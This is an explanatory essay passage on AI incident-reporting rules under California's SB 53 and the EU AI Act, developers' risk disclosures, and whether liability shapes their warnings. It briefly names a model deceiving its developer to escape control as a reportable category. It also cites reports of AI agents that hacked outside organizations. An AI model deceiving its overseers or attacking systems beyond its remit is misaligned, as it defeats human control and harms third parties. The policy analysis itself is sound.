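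California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the GTG-1002 spying campaign under this law. The encryption weaknesses wouldn't have qualified either, since the definition doesn't cover finding a flaw in mathematics.

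Europe's rules cover more kinds of harm, including serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but their scope is also disputed. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied.

The reports go to officials rather than to potential victims such as hospitals, and California exempts them from its public records law. The state's emergency office is to publish an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027, which is far too slow for a security team. Officials may pass information on sooner, but the law doesn't require them to tell the people at risk.

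SB 53 does more for the public through its regular disclosures. The largest developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Because they must do this for every new model, a reassuring report is informative too. Developers can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why. Every three months or so, the largest developers also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

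SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could break this rule by falsely reassuring the public or by knowingly exaggerating a danger to advertise its model. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for a company as large as Anthropic, but a case brought by the attorney general would be embarrassing. Because vague statements are harder to prove false than precise ones, even this rule gives lawyers a reason to prefer vagueness.

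### What is documented about motive

Some legal motives are easy to document. Anthropic had to list its risks to sell shares to the public, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish risk summaries. These duties explain why the documents exist, but not why a company chose a particular phrase.

The law doesn't explain everything developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both released frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023, two years before California required them. OpenAI issued its forecast about hacking three weeks before SB 53 took effect, but the law didn't require it. The forecast was also too vague to be much use against failure-to-warn claims, so legal protection probably wasn't its purpose.

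Claims about hidden legal motives rest mostly on inference. In his *Wall Street Journal* column *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "share a growing fear of liability" and advised readers to consider who is liable when these companies talk about danger. He compared them to BMW and Mercedes, which cited costs when they paused a more automated form of driving, and said he was "convinced" that the real reason was liability. He may well be right about the carmakers, but a plausible motive in their industry is weak evidence about the motives of AI developers.

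The opposite suspicion, that lawyers have made developers' warnings vaguer, has no better support. No public memo appears to show a lawyer at either company removing a detail from a warning or advising an executive to keep quiet. If executives at the companies sued in November became noticeably less willing to give odds of disaster afterward, while executives elsewhere did not, fear of litigation would be a likely cause. The suit might also produce internal emails about what to publish, although legal privilege would normally keep the lawyers' own advice confidential.
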